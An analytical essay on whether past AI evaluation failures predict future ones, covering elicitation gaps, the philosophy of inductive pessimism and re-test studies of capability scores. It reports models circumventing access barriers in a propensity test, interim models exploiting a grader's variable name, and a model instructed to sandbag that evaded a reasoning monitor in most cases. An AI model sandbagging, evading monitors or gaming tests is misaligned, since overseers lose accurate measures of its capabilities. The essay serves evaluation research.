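# Whether past failures of AI evaluations predict future failures after evaluators change their methods

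## What an AI evaluation claims and how it can fail

An AI evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, used to draw a conclusion about what an AI model can do or will do. Companies that build large models, government institutes and outside firms all run evaluations before a model is released. The results help determine whether the model is released, who gets access to it, and which safeguards it has. Evaluators have sometimes missed things a model could do, or judged a model safer than it later proved to be, and they have generally changed their methods after finding such mistakes. It is unclear how well these past mistakes predict future ones, because they happened under methods that evaluators have since replaced, and the new methods have had little time to fail.

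Some evaluations measure capability, meaning what a model can do when it is well prompted, equipped and trained for the task. Others measure propensity, meaning what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, which makes it a propensity evaluation.

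### From scores to a release decision

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains good examples of both kinds of evaluation.

The capability example comes from biology. OpenAI's rules define "High" capability as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Its staff assume that the main obstacle for novices is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill, so they gave Astra 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Each question describes a laboratory scenario followed by four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that developed the questions, tested 36 virologists, who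 averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%.

That figure needed an adjustment, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biological questions and a refusal looks like a wrong answer. The company therefore also reports a score that counts every refusal as correct. It did the same for three further tests of laboratory skill:

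| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (errors planted in published protocols) | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Astra passes three of the four thresholds with the adjustment and two without it. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat the model as High, which brings a set of safeguards. It added that later studies in real laboratories might change the conclusion.

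To measure propensity, OpenAI built a test called Respecting Warnings. Each run starts in a professional work environment just after the model has met a barrier, such as an access-denied error, and the desired behavior is to leave the barrier alone. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI compared Astra only with its predecessor, not with an expert threshold. It concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol based on this and other results, including a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior.

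*Declare and Justify* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the general procedure for AI evaluations. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for those harms, and try to get the model to do the tasks. If it can, they trigger some action. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that benchmarks and expert tests led the company to place Astra at "Critical", its top level, for cybersecurity, and that it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. If a model cannot do the proxy tasks, evaluators infer that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy, though they seldom state this inference explicitly.

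### Why a failed attempt proves little

The unstated inference from a model's failure to its lack of a capability is the weak point. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success establishes a capability, because the model has just demonstrated it, while a failure establishes only that this attempt did not bring it out. Someone else might bring it out with a better method.

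Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute lists techniques such as giving the model a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticize one another. The institute estimates that elicitation can improve performance about as much as using five to twenty times as much computing in training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation measured and the performance better elicitation gets from the same model. This gap can be large. For example, a new set of tools and instructions raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one kind of software exploit from 5% to 71%.

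Let *s* be the measured score, *g* the elicitation gap and *T* the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. The model's real capability is *s* + *g*, where *g* ≥ 0, so the test gives a lower bound on capability. If *s* ≥ *T*, the model has reached the dangerous level regardless of *g*. If *s* < *T*, the evaluator can call the model safe only by showing that *g* < *T* − *s*. The decision to release therefore needs an upper bound on capability, which the test does not provide because it contains no information about *g*.

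OpenAI states in the system card that evaluations give a lower bound on capability, but it also used its biology results as evidence of an upper bound. Astra scored below the Critical threshold on all four tests of biological design, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical. On the closest of the four, a prediction task for engineered viral shells, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. The conclusion is sound if better elicitation would add less than 0.072. That may well be the case, but the argument for it has to rest on something other than the score. The same limit applies to the cybersecurity results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing firm Irregular. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in real systems, which shows that it can do so. It left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, but that is much weaker evidence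 that it can't solve them.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Clymer, 2025) defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound, not just a lower bound, and sets out the conditions it must meet to do so. For human misuse, Clymer thinks the condition is fairly simple, namely that the evaluators' own team of attackers must be more capable than the people it stands in for. A hundred full-time contractors, for example, are probably more capable than lone terrorists. Barnett and Thiergart agree in principle but doubt that current evaluations meet this condition, and they point out that a well-resourced state is harder to match.

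The main disagreement is about models that act on their own initiative. Evaluators then have to rule out sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model on an evaluation, and also elicit abilities that no human knows how to demonstrate. Barnett and Thiergart think that current methods cannot do this. Clymer calls it "a messy empirical question" and gives conditions under which further training would remove the underperformance. He relied partly on his judgment in early 2025 that models were not yet capable of targeted sandbagging, which later evidence has weakened. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases. Because Astra was following instructions, the result is evidence about what models can do and doesn't show whether any model sandbags unprompted.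 On balance, an evaluation should by default be treated as giving a lower bound on a model's abilities, and an evaluator who wants to claim an upper bound needs a separate argument for it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a hidden dangerous capability.

Propensity scores have a related difficulty that is in one way worse. A run in which the model misbehaves proves that it sometimes will, but a clean record proves little, as OpenAI concedes about a test in which Astra made no attacks on planted targets. A rate between these extremes is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often the model misbehaves elsewhere. OpenAI deliberately picks awkward situations, which pushes the rate above what ordinary use would produce, while a model that recognizes a test may behave better there than elsewhere. The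 19% rate comes from the situations in Respecting Warnings, most of them low-stakes, and applies to other situations only to the extent that they resemble these.

### What counts as a failure, and which way it points

An evaluation failure is a conclusion from an evaluation that later evidence about the same model or system shows to be wrong. A higher score obtained later is not enough if the conclusion still holds. For example, a higher virology score for Astra next year would not reveal a failure, because OpenAI already treats the model as High. Evidence that Astra could have designed a dangerous new pathogen all along would reveal one.

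Evaluators can underestimate a capability, usually through weak elicitation, or overestimate it, for instance when the test questions were in the training data. They can also judge a model's conduct to be better or worse than it is. Underestimating a capability and overestimating good conduct both make a model look less dangerous than it is, so the clearest way to describe an error's direction is to say whether the evaluation understated or overstated the risk.

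Errors in a measurement also differ from errors in the conclusion drawn from it. The Astra card has several measurement errors that OpenAI caught itself. Its staff found a misconfiguration in a health test and corrected the published scores 19 days after release. In a test of finding browser flaws, a public grading program could not accurately trace the cause of a flaw, which capped scores. In a protein-binding test, some interim versions of the model used a variable name containing "single_true" to work out how many correct answers to expect. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, may partly reflect memory. On one task it failed with the flaw it had been given, recalled another published flaw, and used that one to break in. Recall of this kind weakens the score even as a lower bound on skill, because the success shows less skill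 than the score suggests.

An accurate measurement can still lead to a wrong conclusion. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist, treats evaluations as laboratory experiments. She argues that finding errors added to published protocols does not show that a model can help someone whose own experiment has failed. Her example fits ProtocolQA fairly well. OpenAI's score of 41.36% could be correct and still be a poor guide to how much the model would help a novice. More questions or a better grader would not help, because the problem is the link between the proxy task and the harm.

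### Four facts about each failure

To learn from past failures, one has to describe each in the same terms: its cause, its direction, its size, and whether the evaluators had already revised the method after an earlier failure.

Cause is the hardest to define, because a broad enough label covers any failure. "Weak elicitation" could mean that the model lacked tools or that it refused to answer. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) has a usable rule, written for sorting the mistakes of AI agents. Two incidents belong together if the same concrete measure would have detected or prevented both, and general advice to be more careful does not count. By that rule, missing tools and refusals are separate causes, because giving the model a command line does nothing about refusals.

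The direction of a failure follows the convention above. Its size has two entries: the change in the score and whether that change altered the decision. Counting refusals as correct raised Astra's score on TroubleshootingBench by 15 points but didn't alter the decision, because the model was already over the threshold. On the tacit-knowledge test, the same adjustment raised its score by 27 points and put it over the threshold.

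The last fact bears most directly on the main question. A revised method is one that evaluators changed in response to a known failure. When OpenAI suspected that Astra remembered the flaws in ExploitBench, it built a new version from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. If the new version also misleads, its failure would be evidence about how well revisions work, unlike a failure of the original.

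### The failures nobody found

Any list of evaluation failures has two gaps, and they distort it in different ways.

A failure comes to light only when somebody re-tests the model or an incident exposes it. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have often drawn hidden capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Incidents can also prompt a revision, as when Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) collects 36 publicly documented incidents in which measurement of AI systems failed. Nineteen of them, including all five classed as evaluation failures, triggered no alert and were found through audits, manual review or complaints. The count leaves out any failures that nobody has found.

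Some failures are also more likely to be found than others. Researchers who re-test a model are mostly looking for capabilities that the first test missed, so a list of known failures will be weighted toward underestimates even if overestimates are common. If a method is two years old and its replacement is two months old, researchers have had much longer to find failures in the old one, so the replacement will look more reliable even if it is no better. A known failure can also make researchers look harder, which can raise the count of failures even when the new method is an improvement.

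The other gap is that hardly anyone counts the evaluations that were right, and a failure rate is the number of wrong evaluations divided by the number of all evaluations. Suppose that ten failures are known and that half of all failures come to light, so that there were 20 in total. The true failure rate is 50% if evaluators drew 40 conclusions in the period, but 5% if they drew 400. Even a full count of evaluations would not quite close the gap, because of the lower-bound argument. A finding that a model lacks some capability can be refuted but never finally confirmed, so most such findings can only be described as not yet contradicted.

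Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalog of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents. A generative system itself acted in 336 of the events, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. The share rose to 40% when they left out the ten websites that had contributed the most records. They conclude that the figure reflects how the records were collected, and they decline to estimate any failure rate from it. In this they follow NASA, which warns that reports to its voluntary aviation incident system cannot show how often incidents happen.

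### Three questions in one

Whether past failures predict future ones is too broad to answer as a single question. It combines three questions, and the same record can support different answers to them.

A revision to an evaluation usually targets a cause of failure, and may well remove it. For example, new test questions keep models from relying on memorized answers, at least until the questions leak. To predict whether the same cause will recur, we need a list of past causes that shows which ones came back after a revision. Not knowing the total number of evaluations does little harm here.

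The overall failure rate can persist even if no cause ever recurs, provided that new causes appear as fast as evaluators remove old ones. New models bring new causes. For example, Astra's frequent refusals distorted some biology scores far more than earlier models' refusals had. Whether the rate will persist is the question that most needs a denominator, the total number of evaluations, so a list of failures alone helps least in answering it.

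Capability tests should keep erring towards underestimates, whatever the method, until elicitation is close to complete. This is because an evaluator can fall short of a model's best performance in many ways but can exceed it only by mismeasuring. Past failures can be checked against this expectation, with allowance for the fact that evaluators re-test mainly to look for more capability, which makes underestimates more likely to be found. The likely direction of error is also the most immediately useful thing to know, because it lets an evaluator leave more room on that side of the reported score even without knowing the cause or frequency of errors.

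## Arguments about whether an old error rate applies to a new method

The simplest argument for applying an old error rate to a new evaluation is that evaluations have often been wrong, so the next one will be wrong about as often. But the next evaluation usually uses a different method, and the argument depends on whether the change in method affects the error rate.

### The reference class problem

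A failure rate always belongs to a reference class, the set of past cases from which someone takes a rate to predict a new case. Any evaluation falls into many such classes. OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench, for example, is a cybersecurity evaluation, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and a test that its makers revised because they suspected memorization. Suppose these classes had the following histories (the numbers are invented, and the last column is a 95% confidence interval):

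| Reference class | Past evaluations | Later found wrong | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity evaluations | 200 | 20 | 10% | 6–15% |
| Tests of exploiting software flaws | 30 | 9 | 30% | 15–49% |
| Tests revised because of suspected memorization | 5 | 3 | 60% | 15–95% |

All three rates are correct, but they give different predictions for the same test. The narrowest class resembles the new test most closely, but its rate is very uncertain because it includes only five cases. The rate for the broadest class is precise, but most cases in that class have little in common with the new test.

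The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every main interpretation of probability faces the reference class problem. On his view, probabilities are always relative to some condition. A test has one probability of failure given that it concerns cybersecurity and another given that its makers revised it, and neither is the single true rate. An evaluator still has to choose one to act on. Treating the probability as a degree of belief doesn't help, according to *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), because the evaluator still needs to know which objective facts should constrain that belief. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across a large set of predictions made at once. Those tools cannot settle an individual case, however, and an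 evaluator usually has to decide about one model.

Choosing a reference class therefore requires an argument about which shared features cause failures. Philosophers of science have debated a similar question about scientific theories for decades.

### The pessimistic induction

Scientific realists hold that well-tested theories are at least approximately true, and cite their success as evidence. Laudan, in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), listed twelve theories that were successful in their day but relied on things we now think do not exist. One was the theory that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. Augustin Fresnel's version implied that a bright spot should appear at the center of a disc's shadow, and experimenters found the spot. Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory whose central terms still refer to something real, one could find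 six whose terms do not. Many readers inferred that because most successful theories of the past were false, most successful theories of today probably are too. An AI evaluation that met the standards of its day and later proved wrong corresponds to a theory on Laudan's list.

Critics have objected to how failed scientific theories are counted, and most of their objections also apply to records of AI evaluations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* raises the questions of where the six-to-one ratio comes from and how to count theories. It also describes a study in which Moti Mizrahi drew 40 theories at random from a collection of 124. Scientists still accepted 72% of them, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%. Random sampling avoids the bias of a list of theories chosen because they failed, although "accepted" only means that nobody has overturned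 the theory yet.

A second problem is what Marc Lange calls the turnover fallacy, which Devitt, in *Realism/Anti-Realism*, uses against the pessimists. Scientists replace false theories more often than true ones, so false theories accumulate in the historical record even if most theories at any given time are true. Suppose a developer runs ten tests a year for ten years. Nine are sound and never change, while the tenth is faulty and is replaced each year by another faulty one. Over the ten years, 10 of the 19 tests used (53%) were faulty, but in any one year only 10% were.

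Peter Lewis's objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, concerns base rates. Suppose that true theories always succeed, that false ones succeed only 5% of the time, and that one theory in 50 is true. Because true theories are so rare, only about 29% of successful theories are true, even though success is a good test of truth. Similarly, the share of an evaluator's "safe" findings that turn out wrong depends on both the quality of the test and how many of the tested models are dangerous. If dangerous models become more common as capabilities improve, that share can rise even if the test stays equally good at catching them.

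### Whether a change of method breaks the link

Devitt's main reply is that scientists have become much better at finding out about things they cannot observe directly. If so, the trend in their success rate matters more than its average over all of history. A pessimist would have to show both that past scientists were usually wrong and that they were not becoming less wrong, which Devitt thinks is unlikely. He allows that scientists may have improved too slowly to justify full confidence, in which case a realist can claim less. Similarly, an old failure rate for AI evaluations should count for less if the rate has been falling, but someone has to measure the fall because evaluators can revise their methods without improving them.

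Roush, in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction*, argues that a relevant change of method blocks the induction from past errors to future ones, even before anyone shows that the new method is better. She first explains that a record of errors could matter because our confidence should match our reliability, which she measures as the probability that a claim is true given that a person believes it, written P(*q* | B(*q*)). If you give rain a 30% chance whenever the forecaster does, and it has rained on 60% of those days, you should raise your estimate to 60%, even if you can find nothing wrong with today's forecast. Evaluators with a poor record would likewise have to lower their confidence in a new result, even if it looked flawless.

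A record of past errors counts against a new method only if it is evidence about that method's reliability. Roush gives the example of a man who jumps from a 60-story building and says, as he passes the 40th floor, that all is well so far. Every floor he has passed supports his optimism, but he also knows that he will hit the ground. Known facts that bear on the outcome can defeat an induction, however many cases support it. Roush regards a change of method as such a fact, so anyone who applies the old error rate to the new method must show that the new method is as unreliable as the old one.

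Roush also gives a way to compare two methods without waiting for their track records. One method is more reliable than another if it is more likely to catch some errors and at least as likely to catch the rest, provided that people apply both equally well. Many revisions of AI evaluations would not meet this condition. A rebuilt test with fresh questions protects better against memorization, but if it has fewer questions than the original, its scores vary more by chance. Roush accepts that methods can involve such trade-offs, and that general progress is not enough because the improvement has to affect the method behind the particular conclusion. Better grading, for example, does not stop a model from refusing questions.

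Roush is right that an old error rate becomes much weaker evidence when the method changes in a way that bears on its errors. Her argument about the burden of proof is harder to apply to AI safety. In her debate, the pessimist is trying to talk people out of beliefs for which they have good evidence. An evaluator who declares a model safe is asking others to accept a risk, so it is reasonable to ask that evaluator for evidence that the revision worked.

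### The record of past revisions

The obvious reply to Roush is that earlier scientists also changed their methods and still ended up wrong. Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, argues that replies like Devitt's tacitly assume that current theories are privileged. He criticizes Ludwig Fahrbach, among others, who used publication counts to argue that the discarded theories come from the first 5% of all scientific work and that nearly all the leading theories of the last 50 to 80 years have survived. Wray answers that scientists in 1890 or 1950 could have said the same about their own recent theories and would have been wrong. Pessimists have also argued, as Stanford (2003) notes, that past and present theories differ at most in degree.

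Roush anticipates the objection that our predecessors had also changed methods. She replies that if they had, the failures before them gave them no reason to expect their own. By her reasoning, the same holds after each change of method, so our predecessors' failures give us no reason to expect that we will fail.

I find this reply too quick, because it overlooks what the changed methods have in common. 

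Suppose that a test fails, evaluators correct it, the corrected test fails for a different reason, and they correct it again. Unlike the original, the second and third versions are both attempts to repair a known failure, so the second version's failure is evidence about how well repairs work. This evidence would be weaker if evaluators changed how they make repairs, for example by starting to try out each one on a model whose abilities they already knew. The third version's use of a different method does not weaken it, because every revised method differs from its predecessor.

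In the example of the ten tests, a prediction about the newest version of the tenth test should draw on its earlier replacements, all of which were faulty, and ignore the nine sound tests. The most useful figure for judging a revised evaluation is therefore how often a method failed again after evaluators corrected it.

Suppose evaluators corrected 20 methods and drew one conclusion with each, and researchers later checked all 20 conclusions and found eight (40%) wrong. Two of the eight (10% of all the conclusions) were wrong because of the problem the correction was meant to fix, and six were wrong for other reasons. An evaluator who has fixed a memorization problem can cite 10% as the chance that memorization will cause another wrong conclusion, but the chance of a wrong conclusion for any reason is 40%.

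The past failure rate of revised methods is a limited guide to how a new one will perform. Evaluators revise methods where they have found failures, so revised methods probably cover more than their share of difficult subjects. Evaluators may also be getting better at repairing methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues similarly against Wray that scientists in different periods were not equally justified in trusting their theories, and that Einstein's theory of gravity has far better support than the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy ever had. Even a 40% failure rate leaves 60% of the conclusions standing. *Antirealism* criticizes the pessimistic induction for treating the fact that inductive reasoning can fail as an assurance that it will.

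### Alternatives that nobody thought of

Some errors survive better testing because no one has considered the correct possibility. Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues that scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of the rival that later replaced their theory, so present scientists are probably failing in the same way. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) explains that this induction is about theorists, unlike the older induction about theories. That makes it harder to answer by pointing to better evidence for a current theory. *Thinning the Jungle of "Unconceived Alternatives"* (2025) summarizes Stanford's view as holding that the main challenge to realism is our inability to consider all the serious alternatives.

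An evaluator who infers from failed attempts that a model lacks a skill is also reasoning by elimination. More attempts and better grading make the results more accurate for the techniques the evaluator tried, but provide no information about techniques nobody tried. Repeating the original test of GPT-4 Turbo a thousand times would not have shown what the model later achieved with new tools and instructions. Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* applies Stanford's argument to methods, instruments and experiments that nobody has conceived of, which is even closer to the evaluator's position.

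Roush replies that scientists no longer have to think of each alternative theory to rule it out, because since the early twentieth century they have had techniques that exclude whole classes of theories at once. Random assignment in an experiment works without a full list of causes, because it tends to balance out even those that nobody has named. Clymer's condition for human misuse similarly needs no list of attack routes, because a team more capable than the real attackers will probably find whatever they would. The condition does not help with abilities that no human knows how to demonstrate.

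Philosophers disagree about how seriously Stanford's argument threatens scientific realism. Devitt (2009), in *Are Unconceived Alternatives a Problem for Scientific Realism?*, calls it the most powerful challenge to realism but thinks realists can meet it. Magnus (2009) values it because it explains why science falls short when it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that an unconceived theory threatens realism only if it would depart radically from the current one. A similar objection applies to AI evaluations, where the importance of an untried technique depends on the safety margin. A technique that adds two points to a model's score matters a great deal if the model is one point below the danger threshold, but little if it is 30 points below.

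### When people act on a measured relation

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a different reason to distrust old rates. A relation in past data may hold only because of how people were behaving, and they may behave differently once policymakers rely on it.

Suppose unemployment follows *u* = 6 − (*π* − *π*ᵉ)/3, where *π* is inflation and *π*ᵉ is the inflation that workers and employers expect, all in percent. While everyone expects 2%, a year of 5% inflation lowers unemployment from 6% to 5%. A statistician will correctly find that three extra points of inflation go with one point less unemployment. If the government then holds inflation at 5% to keep unemployment low, people come to expect 5%, and unemployment returns to 6%.

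An error record can become a poor guide to future errors when evaluators change their work in response to it. Suppose re-tests have shown that better elicitation usually adds only three points to a score, because the original evaluators spent months on elicitation. If later evaluators add a three-point allowance to their scores but spend only a week on elicitation, better elicitation would add more than three points and the allowance would be too small. Responding to the record can also reduce errors, since a well-known failure may become rarer than the record suggests if it makes evaluators more watchful.

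When developers train a model towards a test, even with no intent to deceive, they change the relation between its test score and its behavior in real work. For example, models might ignore access barriers about 20% of the time both on a test and in real work. If a developer then trains a model on tasks resembling the test, the rate might fall to 5% on the test but only to 15% in real work. Anyone who still treats the test rate as the real rate would then underestimate the risk. On a capability test, the same kind of training can raise the score by more than the underlying skill, so the score overstates what the model can do.

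Lucas proposed basing predictions on things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences. In evaluations, the causes of errors are more stable than error rates. For example, a model without a command line will do badly on tasks that require one, whatever anyone's incentives are.

### When an old rate carries over

These arguments can be combined in a simple formula. For each cause of failure *i*, let *pᵢ* be the share of evaluations in which it arises and *mᵢ* the share of those in which evaluators fail to catch it before drawing a conclusion. If causes rarely overlap, the failure rate is roughly

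*R* = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + …

An old rate carries over when these terms stay about the same, which requires four conditions:

- **Same causes.** Repairs have not removed old causes, and new methods have not added others.
- **Similar target.** The models and tasks resemble the earlier ones, including in how often the models have the capability in question.
- **Same incentives.** Evaluators put in as much effort as before, and developers have not begun training towards the test.
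- **Similar feedback.** Evaluators learn of their mistakes as quickly and as often, and outsiders look for them as hard.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of each condition. A laboratory makes 72 checks of whether a model has a particular hacking skill. The skill is present in 40 of them, and the evaluators find it in 32 and miss it in 8. In the other 32 checks, they correctly report that the skill is absent. Of their 40 findings of absence, 8 are therefore wrong, a failure rate of 20%. Four of the misses happen because the model lacks tools, and four because the evaluators make too few attempts. Outside researchers later re-test every finding of absence and discover all eight errors.

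If nothing changes, 20% is the best estimate for the next round of 72 checks. The table gives the result when one or more conditions change:

| Change | Skill present | Missed | Findings of absence | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 8 | 40 | 20% |
| Evaluators supply the missing tools | 40 | 4 | 36 | 11% |
| Models are stronger | 60 | 12 | 24 | 50% |
| A finding of absence allows an earlier release, and evaluators make fewer attempts | 40 | 20 | 52 | 38% |
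| Evaluators supply the tools, and models are stronger | 60 | 6 | 18 | 33% |

The 11% figure depends on the repair working completely. If the repair prevents only two of the four misses, the share is 16%. A record of past repairs would help in choosing between the two figures. The 38% figure is more speculative. The old record suggests that weaker effort will lead to more misses, but it can't show whether there will be 10 or 20, because nobody made these checks under the new incentives.

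A change in feedback alters the observed failure rate before it alters the true one. If outsiders re-test only a quarter of the 40 findings of absence, they will discover about two of the eight errors. The failure rate will then appear to be two in 40, or 5%, while it is still 20%. The evaluators will also have fewer known mistakes to learn from.

In the last row, the rate at which the evaluators miss the skill has fallen from 20% to 10%, but the share of their "skill absent" findings that are wrong has risen from 20% to 33%. Anyone relying on such a finding should therefore trust it less than before, even though the evaluators could truthfully report that their method had improved.

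## Re-tests that found more capability in the same model

Testing the same model again is the most direct way to find out whether the first test understated what it could do. Because the model hasn't changed, a real rise in its score must come from the testing. Researchers have published such comparisons since 2024, and they partly show whether a cause of error recurs after someone has identified it.

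### Project Naptime

In the first half of 2024, Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests, some of which asked models to find and exploit memory errors in small programs. The model received a program's source code and had to answer with a single string of text that would trigger the error. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that almost worked. Scores were low, and Meta concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense.

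Glazunov and Brand (2024), security researchers at Google's Project Zero, repeated the tests that June with a system called Naptime. Naptime gave the model a code browser, a debugger, a Python interpreter and room to reason, and automatically checked whether each attack worked. Meta had reported that GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer-overflow tests. With Naptime, the same model scored 1.00.

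That gain combined two changes, because Naptime also allowed up to 20 attempts at each task. Glazunov and Brand ran Meta's original prompt themselves, with one attempt and with 20, which makes it possible to separate the two. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores:

| Setup | Buffer overflow, 1 attempt | Buffer overflow, 20 attempts | Memory corruption, 1 attempt | Memory corruption, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
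| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On buffer overflows, the tools accounted for most of the gain. On memory corruption, the tools alone added 0.06 and the extra attempts alone added 0.06, but together they added 0.29. An evaluator who had tried only one of these changes would have concluded that it hardly mattered. One cause of underestimation can hide another, so a fix that achieves little by itself may help much more when combined with a second fix.

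The tools did not help every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflows after 20 attempts with Meta's prompt and 0.21 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models struggled to carry out so many steps in the right order.

Meta's overall conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand refuted Meta's evidence, but they agreed that models needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* recounts that later in 2024, Project Zero used Naptime's successor, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, to find a previously unreported flaw in the database software SQLite. One find by an expert team is not a disruption of cybersecurity, but nobody could have anticipated it from the 0.01 that Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored on buffer overflows with Meta's prompt.

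Meta's next version, CyberSecEval 3, listed the lack of tools and written reasoning as a limitation but kept the same procedure.

### METR's study of post-training

In the same year, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked more broadly how much a model that had already been tested could improve with further work. METR (2024) ran several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, system administration and research questions. The raw model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, succeeded on 5%. The June 2023 version, which had received further training, succeeded on 30%. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the eight-point gain was not statistically significant.

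METR tentatively concluded that a model's abilities are hard to raise dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for such work. METR tried only a limited range of techniques and lacked full access to the model, so the true gap may have been larger. It had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which may have exaggerated the earlier gain.

The result seems to conflict with Naptime's, but the two studies had different baselines. Meta had tested the model without any tools, whereas METR's simplest agent already had a command line. A re-test is most likely to find a large gain where the original evaluators left out something basic. More elaborate software doesn't guarantee a better score, either. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

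Based on the study, METR recommended training models to follow instructions before testing them and adding a safety margin for later improvements. In its accompanying guidelines, METR tells evaluators to aim for the performance a model could reach with plausible further work, not its current performance.

### The RE-Bench discrepancy

A year later, two organizations' results showed a similar gap. RE-Bench is METR's set of research engineering tasks, scored so that a solution supplied to the model gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. Anthropic ran a modified version of four of the tasks before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and reported an average of 0.24. Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) notes that Anthropic had obtained 0.21 from the previous model, often called Sonnet 3.6, while METR had already obtained 0.51 from that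 model on the same four tasks. The two organizations' scores for the older model therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the 0.03 difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

The cause is unsettled. Anthropic attributed the lack of comparability to infrastructure differences, which it said it aimed to reduce. Stein-Perlman assumes Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but allows that there might be a good reason for it. The modified tasks could also have contributed.

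The discrepancy also doesn't show that Anthropic made the wrong decision. If better elicitation had added the same 0.30 to Sonnet 3.7's score, the model would have reached 0.54, still well short of the expert. Anthropic's main argument was that the model could not perform a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. It succeeded on difficult software repairs 23% of the time, against a threshold of 50%. On a data-cleaning task, however, 13% of its attempts passed against a threshold of 20%, so a fairly small gain from better elicitation would have been enough to reach the threshold.

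Stein-Perlman also objected that developers gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks. On its only test of this kind, Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 with one attempt. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. The number of attempts was still changing the score several-fold about a year after Naptime had measured its effect. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten tries, reasoning that somebody could probably improve a 10% success rate easily.

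### Larger computing budgets

In METR's 2024 study, scores had stopped rising by 500,000 tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. From late 2025, newer models did benefit from larger token budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published with Irregular in March 2026, reports that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. A run at the higher limit cost around $10 on average, so the usual tests left out budgets that many attackers could have afforded.

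AISI's *More compute, more capability* later expressed the effect as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with 80% probability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened one recent model's horizon on cybersecurity tasks from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For current frontier models, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

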